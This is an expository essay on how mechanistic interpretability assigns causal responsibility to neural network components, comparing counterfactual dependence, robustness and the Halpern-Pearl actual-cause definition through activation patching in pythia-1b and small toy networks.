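# Counterfactual dependence and robustness as measures of causal responsibility in neural networks

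## How causes are tested inside a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by the parts of the network that compute them. Much of this work involves assigning causal responsibility. For example, researchers may want to know which components caused a language model to continue a sentence in a particular way. A component is any part of the network that they can alter separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a whole layer.

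Most causal methods alter a component and observe the output. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the reasoning behind this to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that with a cause, "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed", and to David Lewis, who made the idea precise in 1973. On this view, a component is responsible for an output if the output depends on it counterfactually, meaning that the output would have been different had the component's activation (the number or vector of numbers it computes) been different. A rival view measures a component's responsibility by its robustness, meaning how widely its effect holds as the rest of the network or the input varies. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an intermediate definition of "actual cause", which looks for dependence while some other parts stay fixed. The views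 differ mainly in cases where several components could each have produced the output.

### The transformer as a causal graph

Most current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding step turns each token into a vector. The model then keeps one running vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far, and that it does no processing of its own.

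Two kinds of component add vectors to the stream: attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the end of a sentence can bring in information about the subject at the start. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and each adds its own vector. MLP layers work within a single position and consist of neurons, each of which passes a weighted sum through a nonlinear function. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

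*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies grammar in pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers and a stream 2048 numbers wide. Each layer has 8 heads and 8192 neurons, for a total of 128 heads and about 131,000 neurons.

We can draw the network as a directed graph, with each component as a node and an arrow wherever one component's output can enter another's calculation. The graph has no cycles because information runs only from earlier layers to later ones. A head in layer 3 has arrows to components in every later layer, since whatever it adds to the shared stream stays in the sum. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) stresses that every component of a transformer has a bypass, because the stream carries earlier results past it, and that for an attention head the other heads in its layer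 form a bypass too. Altering one component therefore still lets a great deal of information about the input reach the output.

A graph of this kind provides most of a structural causal model. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes such a model as having exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. An intervention that sets a variable X to a value x replaces X's equation with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The equations have a direction, so if X = U + Y, changing Y changes X, but setting X does not change Y. When there are no cycles, fixing the exogenous variables gives exactly one solution, which can be found by working through the equations in order.

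A transformer fits this definition. The input tokens are the exogenous variables, the activations are the endogenous ones, and the trained weights determine the equations. A forward pass, one run of the model from input to output, solves the equations in order.

Researchers know a neural network's equations exactly, which isn't true of most systems that scientists model in this way. An epidemiologist, for example, has to make assumptions about how smoking, genes and cancer affect one another. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction*, all the low-level causal facts about a neural network are, in an obvious sense, already known, and researchers can measure and set every variable with perfect precision. The field exists because a list of weights is not enough to understand the network. Every question of the form "what would the output have been if this activation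 had been different?" has a definite answer, and one forward pass is enough to compute it. Two people can therefore agree on every such answer and still disagree about whether a component was responsible, because they disagree about which answers count.

Researchers cannot test every combination of components in a network. The 128 attention heads of pythia-1b alone form 2^128 subsets, roughly 3.4 × 10^38, so in practice researchers alter components one at a time or in a few well-chosen groups.

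### One patching run, step by step

The most common way to test a cause inside a neural network is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on a second, chosen input. Subject-verb agreement is a good example because the two inputs can differ by a single word. A competent model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The manager", and "are" to "is" after "The managers".

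The usual measure of the experiment's outcome is the logit difference, here the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". A positive value means that the model favours the singular. Softmax turns logits into log-probabilities by shifting them all by the same amount, so the logit difference equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. Yao and colleagues measured it in pythia-1b on prompts consisting of "The" and one of sixteen nouns, such as "manager". They subtracted the logit of the other verb from the logit of the verb that agrees with the original noun. The result averaged +6.49 on the original prompts and −6.49 when the noun changed number. A difference of 6.49 corresponds to odds of about 660 to 1 for the right verb over the wrong one.

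A single run then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on "The managers" and store the activations. Researchers label this the corrupted run, although nothing is wrong with the sentence.
2. Run the model on "The manager", the clean run, and note the logit difference.
3. Pick a component, say one attention head at the final position. Run "The manager" again, but when the calculation reaches that head, throw away its output and insert the value stored from "The managers".
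4. Let the rest of the pass continue. Everything before the head is as it was in the clean run, while everything after it computes afresh with the foreign value in the stream.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the clean run.

This procedure, also used in *PatchLens* (2026), takes two prompts and three forward passes. Repeating steps 3 to 5 for every head shows which heads the choice of verb depends on.

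In the bare prompt "The manager", the noun is also the last word, so heads don't have to move its number to a later position. In a prompt such as "The guard near the doctors", they must carry the number of "guard" past a plural noun. Yao and colleagues found an average gap of +3.48 in favour of the correct verb on such prompts. Patching head 7 in layer 13 alone changed the gap to −1.25. The model now favoured the plural verb for singular subjects and the singular verb for plural subjects, even though the subject in the prompt was unchanged. Replacing the subject itself would have changed the gap to −3.48, so the patch accounts for 4.73 of a possible 6.96, or 68%.

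Patching results are often reported as the share of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs that a patch restores. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) used agreement prompts in 29 languages and patched attention heads one at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run. For languages that inflect the verb, they scored each head by (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), where each term is a logit difference. The score is 0 if patching the head restores none of the difference between the runs and 1 if it restores all of it.

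We measure the logit difference between the two verbs rather than the probability of "is" mainly because the residual stream is a sum. A component that adds a fixed vector to the stream changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount, whatever the other components contribute. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both verbs equally, for instance by making some verb likely at this point. It also detects components that work against the right answer, which is one of the reasons Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. However, a patch that merely damages the model flattens both logits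 and so pulls their difference towards zero, which can look like a specific effect. Checking the two logits separately guards against this mistake.

### Ablation, noising and denoising

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input to see what changes. Zero is simple, but it has no special meaning for most activations. An average is less arbitrary, but it may be a value that never occurs. For example, if two neurons' joint activations are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is the centre, which no input produces. In the pythia-1b experiment, mean ablation of head 7 in layer 13 cut the gap from +3.48 to +1.15, so other routes still carried about a third of the preference for the right verb without the head's information about number.

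Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching from a chosen prompt in most situations, because the choice of prompt determines which property changes. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original finds components that respond to the language. The choice of prompt also limits every result, because patching can't find a component that responds the same way to both prompts. For example, comparing "The manager" with "The managers" doesn't reveal what leads the model to expect a verb next.

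Patching can also run in two directions. Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run and asks what breaks. Denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run and asks what comes back. Write Y(input) for the logit difference on an ordinary run, and Y(input, value) for a run on that input with the component set to the given value. Then:

- noising effect = Y(clean) − Y(clean, corrupted value)
- denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean value) − Y(corrupted)

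Noising and denoising can give different results for the same component, as a toy case from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head doesn't restore it, because the neuron needs both words and there is still a random word where "Peace" should be. Denoising the neuron does restore the completion, since its stored value already contains the results of the earlier steps. The results for the head differ because the background, meaning the state of everything other than the component under test, is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising.

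Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect minus the denoising effect an interaction effect, the part of the joint effect of a component and its bypass that is not the sum of their separate effects. They found that it hardly matters for agreement prompts, which differ by one word. The two methods' rankings of attention heads correlated at 0.996 on these prompts, but much more weakly on other tasks.

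### Total effects, direct effects and circuits

A patched component can influence the output along many routes. The five steps above measure its total effect, which is the change in the output when every later component recomputes in response. Its direct effect is the part that reaches the logits through the residual stream alone, with all later components held at the values they had before the patch. Apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a linear function of the final stream, so researchers can estimate a component's direct contribution without another run. They multiply its output by the unembedding columns for "is" and "are" and subtract one result from the other.

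A component's total and direct effects can differ a lot. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) studied subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest total effect of any head, but most of the direct contribution to the verb came from MLP layers downstream of it, especially from neuron 2069 in layer 13. The head writes whether the subject is singular or plural into the residual stream along one direction, and the neuron uses that signal to promote singular or plural verbs. The head's total effect therefore includes the effect it has through the neuron.

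Some of these terms have different meanings in causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics from which patching descends. That field treats the input as the cause and the component as an intermediate step. "Total effect" there means the entire difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, and a patch measures the "indirect effect" of the input through the component. The senses in the last two paragraphs are the useful ones for questions about a component's own responsibility.

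Researchers use many such measurements to assemble a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they claim carries out a behaviour. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. It is complete if it includes every component that contributes, so ablating it should do as much damage as ablating everything. Yao and colleagues identified a circuit for agreement in pythia-1b made up of 18 neurons and one attention head. Mean-ablating these 19 components reduced the gap from +3.48 to +0.76. Ablating the same head together with all the MLP layers from which they had picked the neurons, about 6000 times as many neurons, reduced it only slightly further, to +0.58. They do not present the circuit as complete, because a second head in layer 15 also carries some of the signal.

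Mueller points out that components' effects come in degrees, but researchers usually build a circuit by setting a threshold, keeping the components above it and discarding the rest. A component whose removal changes nothing is therefore discarded, though it may be wrong to exclude it.

### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers have argued for decades over a case of this form, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim and the bottle shatters.

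In one version, Suzy's and Billy's rocks strike the bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have shattered. The shattering therefore doesn't depend on either throw alone, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither throw contributed to it. This is an example of redundancy, in which two or more components are active and each is sufficient for the output. Philosophers call it symmetric overdetermination.

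In the other version, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. Again, the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it. Yet almost everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. This is called preemption. In a network, it occurs when one component produces the output and a backup that would otherwise have produced it does not act.

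A causal model with only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters) can't distinguish these stories, because in both of them the bottle shatters if at least one person throws. Halpern and Pearl made this point in *Causes and Explanations* and added variables for what happens between the throws and the shattering. Let ST and BT stand for the throws, SH for "Suzy's rock hits" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". Then SH = 1 if ST = 1, and the bottle shatters if SH = 1 or BH = 1. The equation for Billy's hit, which also appears in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), makes the two throws asymmetric. BH = 1 only if BT = 1 and SH = 0, so Suzy's hit prevents Billy's, but his doesn't prevent hers.

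The intermediate variables in a neural network are the activations between input and output, all of which can be inspected, so researchers don't have to invent them. Ordinary components can also easily produce both arrangements. Two neurons may feed a later one whose response levels off, so that either alone drives it nearly as high as both together. One component may also suppress another, as seems to happen with certain backup attention heads in language models.

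### Three small networks

Real models mix these arrangements with thousands of other effects, so the examples below use networks small enough to work out by hand. In each network, A1 and A2 are components, y is the output, and the outcome to explain is y = 1. Ablating a component means setting it to 0.

| Network | Values in this run | Equation for the output | Normal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | A1 = 1, A2 = 1 | y = min(1, A1 + A2) | min(1, 2) = 1 |
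| Preempting | A1 = 1, U = 1, A2 = max(0, U − A1) = 0 | y = A1 + A2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Conjunctive | A1 = 1, A2 = 1 | y = max(0, A1 + A2 − 1) | max(0, 1) = 1 |

In the redundant network, the components supply a total of 2, but the output is capped at 1, just as two rocks can break a bottle only once. The preempting network copies the story in which Suzy's rock arrives first. U is Billy's throw, A1 is Suzy's hit, and A2 is Billy's hit, which the negative connection from A1 holds at 0. The conjunctive network has no counterpart in the rock story. Its output stays at 0 until the total input exceeds 1, and then equals the excess. It serves as a comparison in which each component needs the other to affect the output. All three use operations found in real networks. The function max(0, x) is the rectified linear unit, a standard nonlinearity, and min(1, x) can be built from it as 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

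A1 and the output are both 1 in all three networks. On this one input, the networks look the same from outside, although A1 is related to the output differently in each.

How to describe that difference depends on what kind of claim "A1 was responsible" is. Halpern distinguishes actual causality, which concerns a particular event (David's thirty years of smoking gave him cancer last year), from type causality, which concerns general patterns (smoking causes lung cancer). A patching run on one prompt seems to test a claim about a particular event. A circuit for subject-verb agreement seems much more like a general pattern, even though researchers build it from such runs. A component's responsibility could therefore depend on what the output depended on in this run, or on how widely the component's effect holds.

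## The case for counterfactual dependence

Hume defined a cause twice in the same passage. In the first definition, a cause is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. In the second, which Hume presented as a restatement ("in other words"), the second object would not have existed if the first had not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) points out that the two definitions are very different. The first concerns regular succession over many cases, while the second concerns the difference that one event made in one case.

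In *Causation* (1973), Lewis built on the second definition because regularity doesn't distinguish a cause from the things that regularly accompany it. A working barometer's reading and the air pressure always go together. If the pressure had been higher, the reading would have been higher. But if the reading had been higher, the barometer would have been faulty, with the pressure unchanged. So the reading depends on the pressure, but not the other way around.

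Lewis defines an event e as causally dependent on a distinct event c if both occurred and e would not have occurred without c. He evaluates such counterfactuals by ranking possible worlds by their overall similarity to the actual one. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to ours than any world where A holds without C. The most similar world without c normally matches ours until just before c, when a small violation of the laws of nature prevents c. Holding the past fixed in this way stops us from arguing that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would not have been low, and concluding that the barometer's fall caused the storm.

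### Exact interventions

Patching follows this recipe closely because it leaves everything upstream of the component unchanged. Once a researcher has chosen a replacement value, the network's equations determine the result, which avoids the philosophical dispute over which possible world is most similar to ours.

Interventions also separate causes from correlates. Suppose the conjunctive network had an extra neuron that copies A1 but has no arrow to the output. Its activation would predict y as well as A1's does, so observation alone couldn't distinguish them. But setting A1 to 0 changes y from 1 to 0, while setting the copy to 0 leaves y at 1. Real networks may well contain many such copies, since a component can carry information about a noun's number that nothing later uses.

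### Chains of dependence, and influence

Lewis took dependence to be sufficient for causation but not necessary, because of preemption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his solution with two assassins who both aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, holds back. The death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, since B would otherwise have fired. But it does depend on A's bullet being in mid-flight, because by then B has given up. The bullet's being there depends in turn on A's taking aim. Lewis counts c as a cause of e if a chain of such dependences leads from c to e, which makes A's taking aim a cause of the death, but not B's.

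We can try this on the preempting network, where A2 = max(0, U − A1) and y = A1 + A2. A1 feeds directly into the output, so there is no chain to find. If we add a relay D that copies A1 and set y = D + A2, then ablating D gives y = 0, because A1 is still active and holds A2 at 0. The output depends on D, and D depends on A1, so A1 counts as a cause. The solution works only if the backup has already been suppressed by the time the intermediate step occurs. It fails for Suzy and Billy, where the shattering stops Billy's rock from hitting the bottle.

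Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, handled such cases by also considering when and how the effect occurs. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered a moment later and in a slightly different way. In this theory, c influences e if a range of moderate changes to c would have produced a range of changes in whether, when or how e occurred, and c causes e if a chain of influence connects them. Lewis compares the test to wiggling one part of an unfamiliar machine to see what else wiggles.

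One of his examples involves a sergeant and a major who shout "Advance!" at the same moment to soldiers who always obey the higher rank. Removing the major's order changes nothing, because the sergeant's would have sufficed. Replacing it with "Retreat!" sends the soldiers the other way, whereas the same change to the sergeant's order has no effect. In a network, removing an order corresponds to deleting a component's signal, and replacing it corresponds to patching in the opposite signal. These two interventions can give different results, but for head 7 in layer 13 of pythia-1b, mean ablation and patching each had about two-thirds of the largest possible effect, which gives no sign that a second head would have compensated for the loss of the first.

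One difficulty with influence is that almost everything influences almost everything. Even a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock. Lewis replies that influence comes in degrees and that we may ignore negligible amounts, much as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. Researchers do the same when they drop network components with small effects.

The preempting network is a harder case because its output equals max(A1, U), so A1 and U play identical roles. Lowering either one from 1 leaves y at 1, and raising either to 1.5 raises y to 1.5. Suzy's throw stands out from Billy's because the way the bottle shatters depends on her rock's weight, timing and aim. Influence can't pick out A1 in this way because y is a single number without such detail. Attention heads in a real model write vectors, which have more detail, so the test has a better chance of working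 there.

### The hiker and the boulder

Counterfactual dependence is not always transitive, which matters for circuits. Mueller argues that when the output depends on B, and B depends on A, the output often doesn't depend on A. Mueller uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

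Transitivity does hold in many ordinary cases, such as a billiard shot that drives one ball into another. Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, states when it holds. Suppose that A = a causes B = b, and B = b causes C = c, each in the simple sense of dependence. Then C = c depends on A = a if there are alternative values a′, b′ and c′ such that:

1. setting A to a′ makes B take the value b′;
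2. setting A to a′ and B to b′ makes C take the value c′;
3. c′ differs from c.

In the hiker example, a′ is "no boulder" and b′ is "no ducking". The hiker then lives, so c′ is the same as c and the third condition fails.

Mueller thinks these conditions will seldom hold in a neural network, because many neurons feed into B and A alone is unlikely to determine its value. That doesn't seem to follow, because Halpern's conditions apply to one context, which for a network means one input with every other neuron computing as usual. Once we set A to a′, B and the output each take a definite value, so the first two conditions always hold and only the third can fail. Halpern also proves that the conditions are necessary, so checking them is equivalent to altering A and looking at the output. Transitivity can fail if a second route from A cancels the effect of the first, as the boulder's threat cancels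 the benefit of ducking, but having many inputs to B isn't enough to break it.

A chain from A through B to C is also transitive if every path from A to C passes through B and A can bring about every value that B can take, though these conditions aren't necessary. Mueller points out that neurons and heads rarely form such a bottleneck, because the number of paths between two neurons grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. He suggests that chains would be transitive if B were the whole residual vector at the end of a layer, though a whole vector is hard to interpret.

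However, a bottleneck doesn't guarantee transitivity. Halpern discusses a man who plans to set off a bomb with his right hand. A dog bites that hand, so he presses the button with his left. The bite causes the left-handed press, and the bomb would not have exploded without a press, but it would have exploded without the bite. The press is a perfect bottleneck, but transitivity fails because the bite can change only which hand presses the button. Similarly, a single neuron can't produce every possible value of the residual vector, which has 2048 numbers, so it may change the vector only in ways that don't affect the choice of verb.

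Lewis accepted that dependence and influence are not transitive but insisted that causation is. In a case much like the hiker's, an enemy leaves a bomb outside a man's door, and the man finds it, puts out the fuse and survives. Lewis concluded that placing the bomb was a cause of the man's survival, though he admitted some ambivalence. He observed that historians trace causes along chains without checking whether the last event depends on the first. His view would make every component on a path of dependences in a circuit diagram a cause of the output, even if ablating it changes nothing. Mueller is more cautious and advises reading each arrow as a claim only about its two ends.

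### A circuit with a missing beginning

If researchers keep only the components that change the final output, they may lose the ones that explain how an important intermediate signal arises. Mueller shows this in Pythia-70M, a much smaller relative of pythia-1b. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit in that model that continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit's nodes were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a large set of features, few of them active at once. One mechanism copied earlier parts of the list. Another, a succession feature in the attention output of layer 3, promoted the next item. The succession feature had no incoming arrows, so the circuit didn't show how the model computed it.

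Mueller ran the same method again, but used the succession feature's own activation as the outcome instead of the difference between two next-token logits. The new circuit contained features that the original lacked. In layer 0, some features responded to particular numbers. They fed features in layer 1 that responded to sequences of numbers in any order, which fed features in layer 2 for increasing sequences. A parallel chain began with features for all commas and narrowed to commas in lists of numbers. The new circuit also showed that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers rather than to ordered items in general.

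This is one circuit, and Mueller labelled its features by hand. He also found features that fire inside numbered citations, which probably reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts. Keeping every local dependence would make a circuit too large to understand. He therefore recommends keeping only some, using more varied texts, and checking the result on separate data that differ in controlled ways.

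### What single ablation misses

Mueller's other main criticism concerns redundancy. The usual score for a component is the normal output minus the output after ablating that component alone. In the redundant network, ablating A1 gives y = min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so A1 scores 0, and so does A2. In the preempting network, ablating A1 lets A2 rise to 1, which keeps y at 1. Ablating A2 changes nothing because it was already 0, so both components score 0. In the conjunctive network, ablating either component gives max(0, 1 − 1) = 0, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, although the normal output was only 1.

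Single ablation therefore finds no responsible component in two of the three networks. Mueller expects similar omissions in real models. For example, one neuron may detect geographical terms and another political terms, and both may increase the activation of a later neuron that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, either neuron alone would be nearly enough to activate the later one, so a researcher who ablated them separately could discard both.

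Mueller treats preemption as less of a problem. He writes that simple ablation would find the preempting component, A1, and that only the backup, A2, would stay hidden until A1 was removed. This conflicts with his own account of the rocks, where preventing Suzy's throw doesn't save the bottle, and with A1's score of 0 above. Ablation finds A1 only if the backup makes up only part of the loss. Suppose A2 = 0.7 × max(0, U − A1). Ablating A1 raises A2 to 0.7, so y falls from 1 to 0.7 and A1 scores 0.3. In general, if the backup makes up a share r of the loss, A1 scores 1 − r, and a researcher whose threshold is higher than that will discard it. Mueller is right that, once A1 has been found, ablating it makes the backup easy to detect.

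How much this matters depends on how often networks contain such arrangements. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although backup components were known. When several components promote the same output, their contributions often add up, so each has a measurable effect by itself.

Some philosophers would defend even the zeros. *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999) argues that the long debate over how to repair the simple analysis is premature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Northcott (2021) for the claim that preemption doesn't prevent us from identifying causation with dependence. On that view, A1 made no difference to the output and there is nothing further to explain. This is consistent, but it means that no component inside the network is responsible for an output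 of 1, which is odd if we want to explain how the network produced it.

Mueller considers two reasons not to worry about the omissions. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. He replies that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the search could systematically miss particular kinds of feature. The second is that these puzzles concern all-or-nothing causes, whereas effects in a network are continuous. Mueller agrees that this makes partial causes easier to handle, but a component with a near-perfect substitute will still have a very small effect. Similarly, in a chain, A may strongly affect B, and B may strongly affect the output, while A barely affects the output.

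Even so, he concludes that counterfactual theories are sufficient if researchers interpret them correctly. He finds the alternatives less useful. Regularity theories would again count mere correlates as causes. Another theory identifies causation with the transfer of a conserved quantity, but it is unclear what that quantity would be in a transformer. A third counts something as a cause if including it shortens the description of the effect, which could favour a variable that describes the output without helping to produce it. He adds that many rivals to the counterfactual theory arose because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in settings such as clinical trials, but they are easy to obtain in a neural network.

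### Ablating sets and testing in both directions

The obvious fix is to ablate components together. Setting both A1 and A2 to 0 gives y = 0 in all three networks, so the pair always scores 1. This fits Lewis's view of symmetric cases. He called them "useless as test cases because I lack firm naive opinions about them", but allowed that the combination could be a cause even if neither member was.

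A pair's score doesn't show what each member contributed. Any larger set that contains the pair also scores 1, so we need to find the smallest sets that do. In the conjunctive network these are A1 alone and A2 alone, while in the other two networks the only one is the pair. This still doesn't distinguish the redundant network from the preempting one, and the pair's score gives A2 part of the credit in the preempting network, even though A2 was inactive there.

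Searching for such sets takes a lot of computation. The 128 heads of pythia-1b form 8128 pairs, but its neurons form about 8.6 billion. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. But in the redundant network, a greedy search that begins with the component with the largest individual effect can't distinguish A1 and A2 from components unrelated to the output, because all of them have an individual effect of 0.

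Researchers more often ablate a whole circuit they have already found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that ablation reduced accuracy to 0.0% for 69 of 75 circuits in Pythia models, and to 0.44% for the other six. This is good evidence that the circuits contained something the models needed, but not that every part of them contributed.

Comparing the circuit with its complement (everything outside it) is more informative. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a scale on which 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with everything ablated. Faithfulness is the score after ablating the complement, and completeness is the score after ablating the circuit. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. In the redundant network, a circuit containing only A1 has faithfulness 1, because A1 produces the output without A2. But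 its completeness is also 1, the worst possible value, because A2 produces the output without A1. Adding A2 to the circuit lowers completeness to 0. The completeness score can therefore show that a circuit is missing something, but it doesn't identify the missing part.

Mueller also recommends testing in both directions, by ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is inactive. Researchers would keep the component if either test has an effect. The table combines ablation with a closely related test, denoising. In the denoising columns, we start from a corrupted run in which U, A1 and A2 are all 0, and restore one component to its value from the original run.

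| Network | Ablate A1 | Ablate A2 | Ablate both | Denoise A1 | Denoise A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preempting | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conjunctive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Together, these tests distinguish all three networks. Denoising also gives the intuitive answer about preemption. A1 restores the output, while A2 does not, because its value in the original run was 0. Injecting a high value into A2 would instead produce y = 1, which shows what A2 can do rather than what it did. The result also depends on the corrupted run. If the second input switched off A1 but left U at 1, A2 would take over and there would be no loss to restore. (Another repair, holding A2 at 0 while ablating A1, belongs to Halpern and Pearl's theory.)

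Experiments on language models increasingly report tests of both necessity and sufficiency. Yao and colleagues call a component necessary if mean ablation brings the agreement gap close to zero, and sufficient if changing its activations has roughly the same effect as swapping a singular subject for a plural one. They prefer this test of sufficiency to faithfulness partly because the complement of a single component is hard to define.

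Necessity and sufficiency can also pick out sets of very different sizes, because disrupting a few connections can break a behaviour that needs many more to produce it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how models process the difference between living and non-living things. The circuits that could reproduce the behaviour were often large, but patching corrupted values into the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested, which included GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B.

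### Four scores for one subcircuit

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* applies these ideas in a network small enough for the researchers to list every subcircuit. It has two hidden layers of two neurons each, and it computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several different subcircuits reproduce its answers on all four possible inputs. To choose between them, the study treats each candidate subcircuit as a single component and the rest of the network as its environment, then exchanges activations between a clean and a corrupted run. It assigns four scores:

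- Sufficiency is high if a clean subcircuit restores the clean output in a corrupted environment.
- Necessity is high if a corrupted subcircuit disrupts the output in a clean environment.
- Completeness is high if a clean environment cannot restore the output of a corrupted run without the subcircuit.
- Independence is high if corrupting the environment leaves the output of a clean run intact.

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only number 34 had the highest score for both completeness and independence. The decisive evidence came from patching the environment, which tests whether the rest of the network could have produced the answer or was needed for it.

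The four scores overlap. Sufficiency and independence both describe a clean subcircuit in a corrupted environment, while necessity and completeness both describe a corrupted subcircuit in a clean environment. If every activation stayed at its assigned value, each pair would test the same hybrid run. The scores in a pair can differ when neurons outside the patch recompute their values, because patching either the subcircuit or the environment then changes part of the other. So the ranking may reflect how the effects of a patch spread as well as which neurons produced the output.

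Even in this tiny network, the scores didn't identify a unique circuit. Subcircuit 34 specifies which neurons to keep, but those neurons can be connected in several ways, and all the variants compared received the same scores.

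## The case for dependence with other components held fixed

If we ablate A1 in the preempting network while holding A2 at 0, its value in the original run, the output falls from 1 to 0. The output did depend on A1, but ablating A1 alone didn't show this because the backup responded.

Halpern and Pearl built their definition of an actual cause around dependence with other factors held fixed. *Causes and Explanations* motivates it with a legal case in which two fires advance on a house. Fire A burns the house down, but fire B would have done so a little later. Many juries would still call fire A the actual cause. The destruction depends on fire A if we suppose that firefighters arrive after fire A but before fire B. But it also depends on fire B if we suppose that fire A never started, and nobody wants to blame fire B. So the definition has to restrict which suppositions are allowed, and its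 successive versions differ mainly in that restriction.

### The three conditions

The simplest version is the one Halpern published in 2015, usually called the modified definition. It uses a witness, which is a set of other variables that we hold fixed while changing the candidate cause, so that a hidden dependence shows. A set of components X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if:

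1. X has the values x in the actual run, and φ occurs;
2. there are alternative values x′ for X, and a witness W, such that φ fails when we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual values;
3. no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

Write M for the network, u for the input and w for the values that W has in the original run. The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", ¬ means "not", and square brackets contain interventions. The conditions then become:

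1. (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ
2. (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
3. X is minimal

The witness, the set of components held fixed, may be empty, so a component whose ablation alone removes the outcome is always an actual cause. The third condition excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Halpern remarks that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping the cigarette and sneezing.

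To apply this to the three small networks, let each component take only the values 0 and 1, and let the outcome be that y is at least 1. (In the preempting network, forcing A2 to 1 while A1 is active would give y = 2, which we don't want to count as losing the output.)

In the preempting network, A1 is a cause, with A2 as its witness. U, which drives the backup, is not a cause, because setting it to 0 leaves A1 and y at 1, even when A1 or A2 is held at its actual value. U isn't part of a larger cause either. Setting both A1 and U to 0 removes the output, but A1 meets the conditions without U, so the pair isn't minimal.

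In the redundant network, neither component alone is a cause. If we set A1 to 0, A2 is still 1, and holding it there keeps y at 1. Setting both to 0 gives y = 0, so the pair is the cause and each member is part of a cause. In the conjunctive network, each component is a cause with an empty witness. The definition distinguishes all three networks and, unlike single ablation, gives the intuitive answer about preemption.

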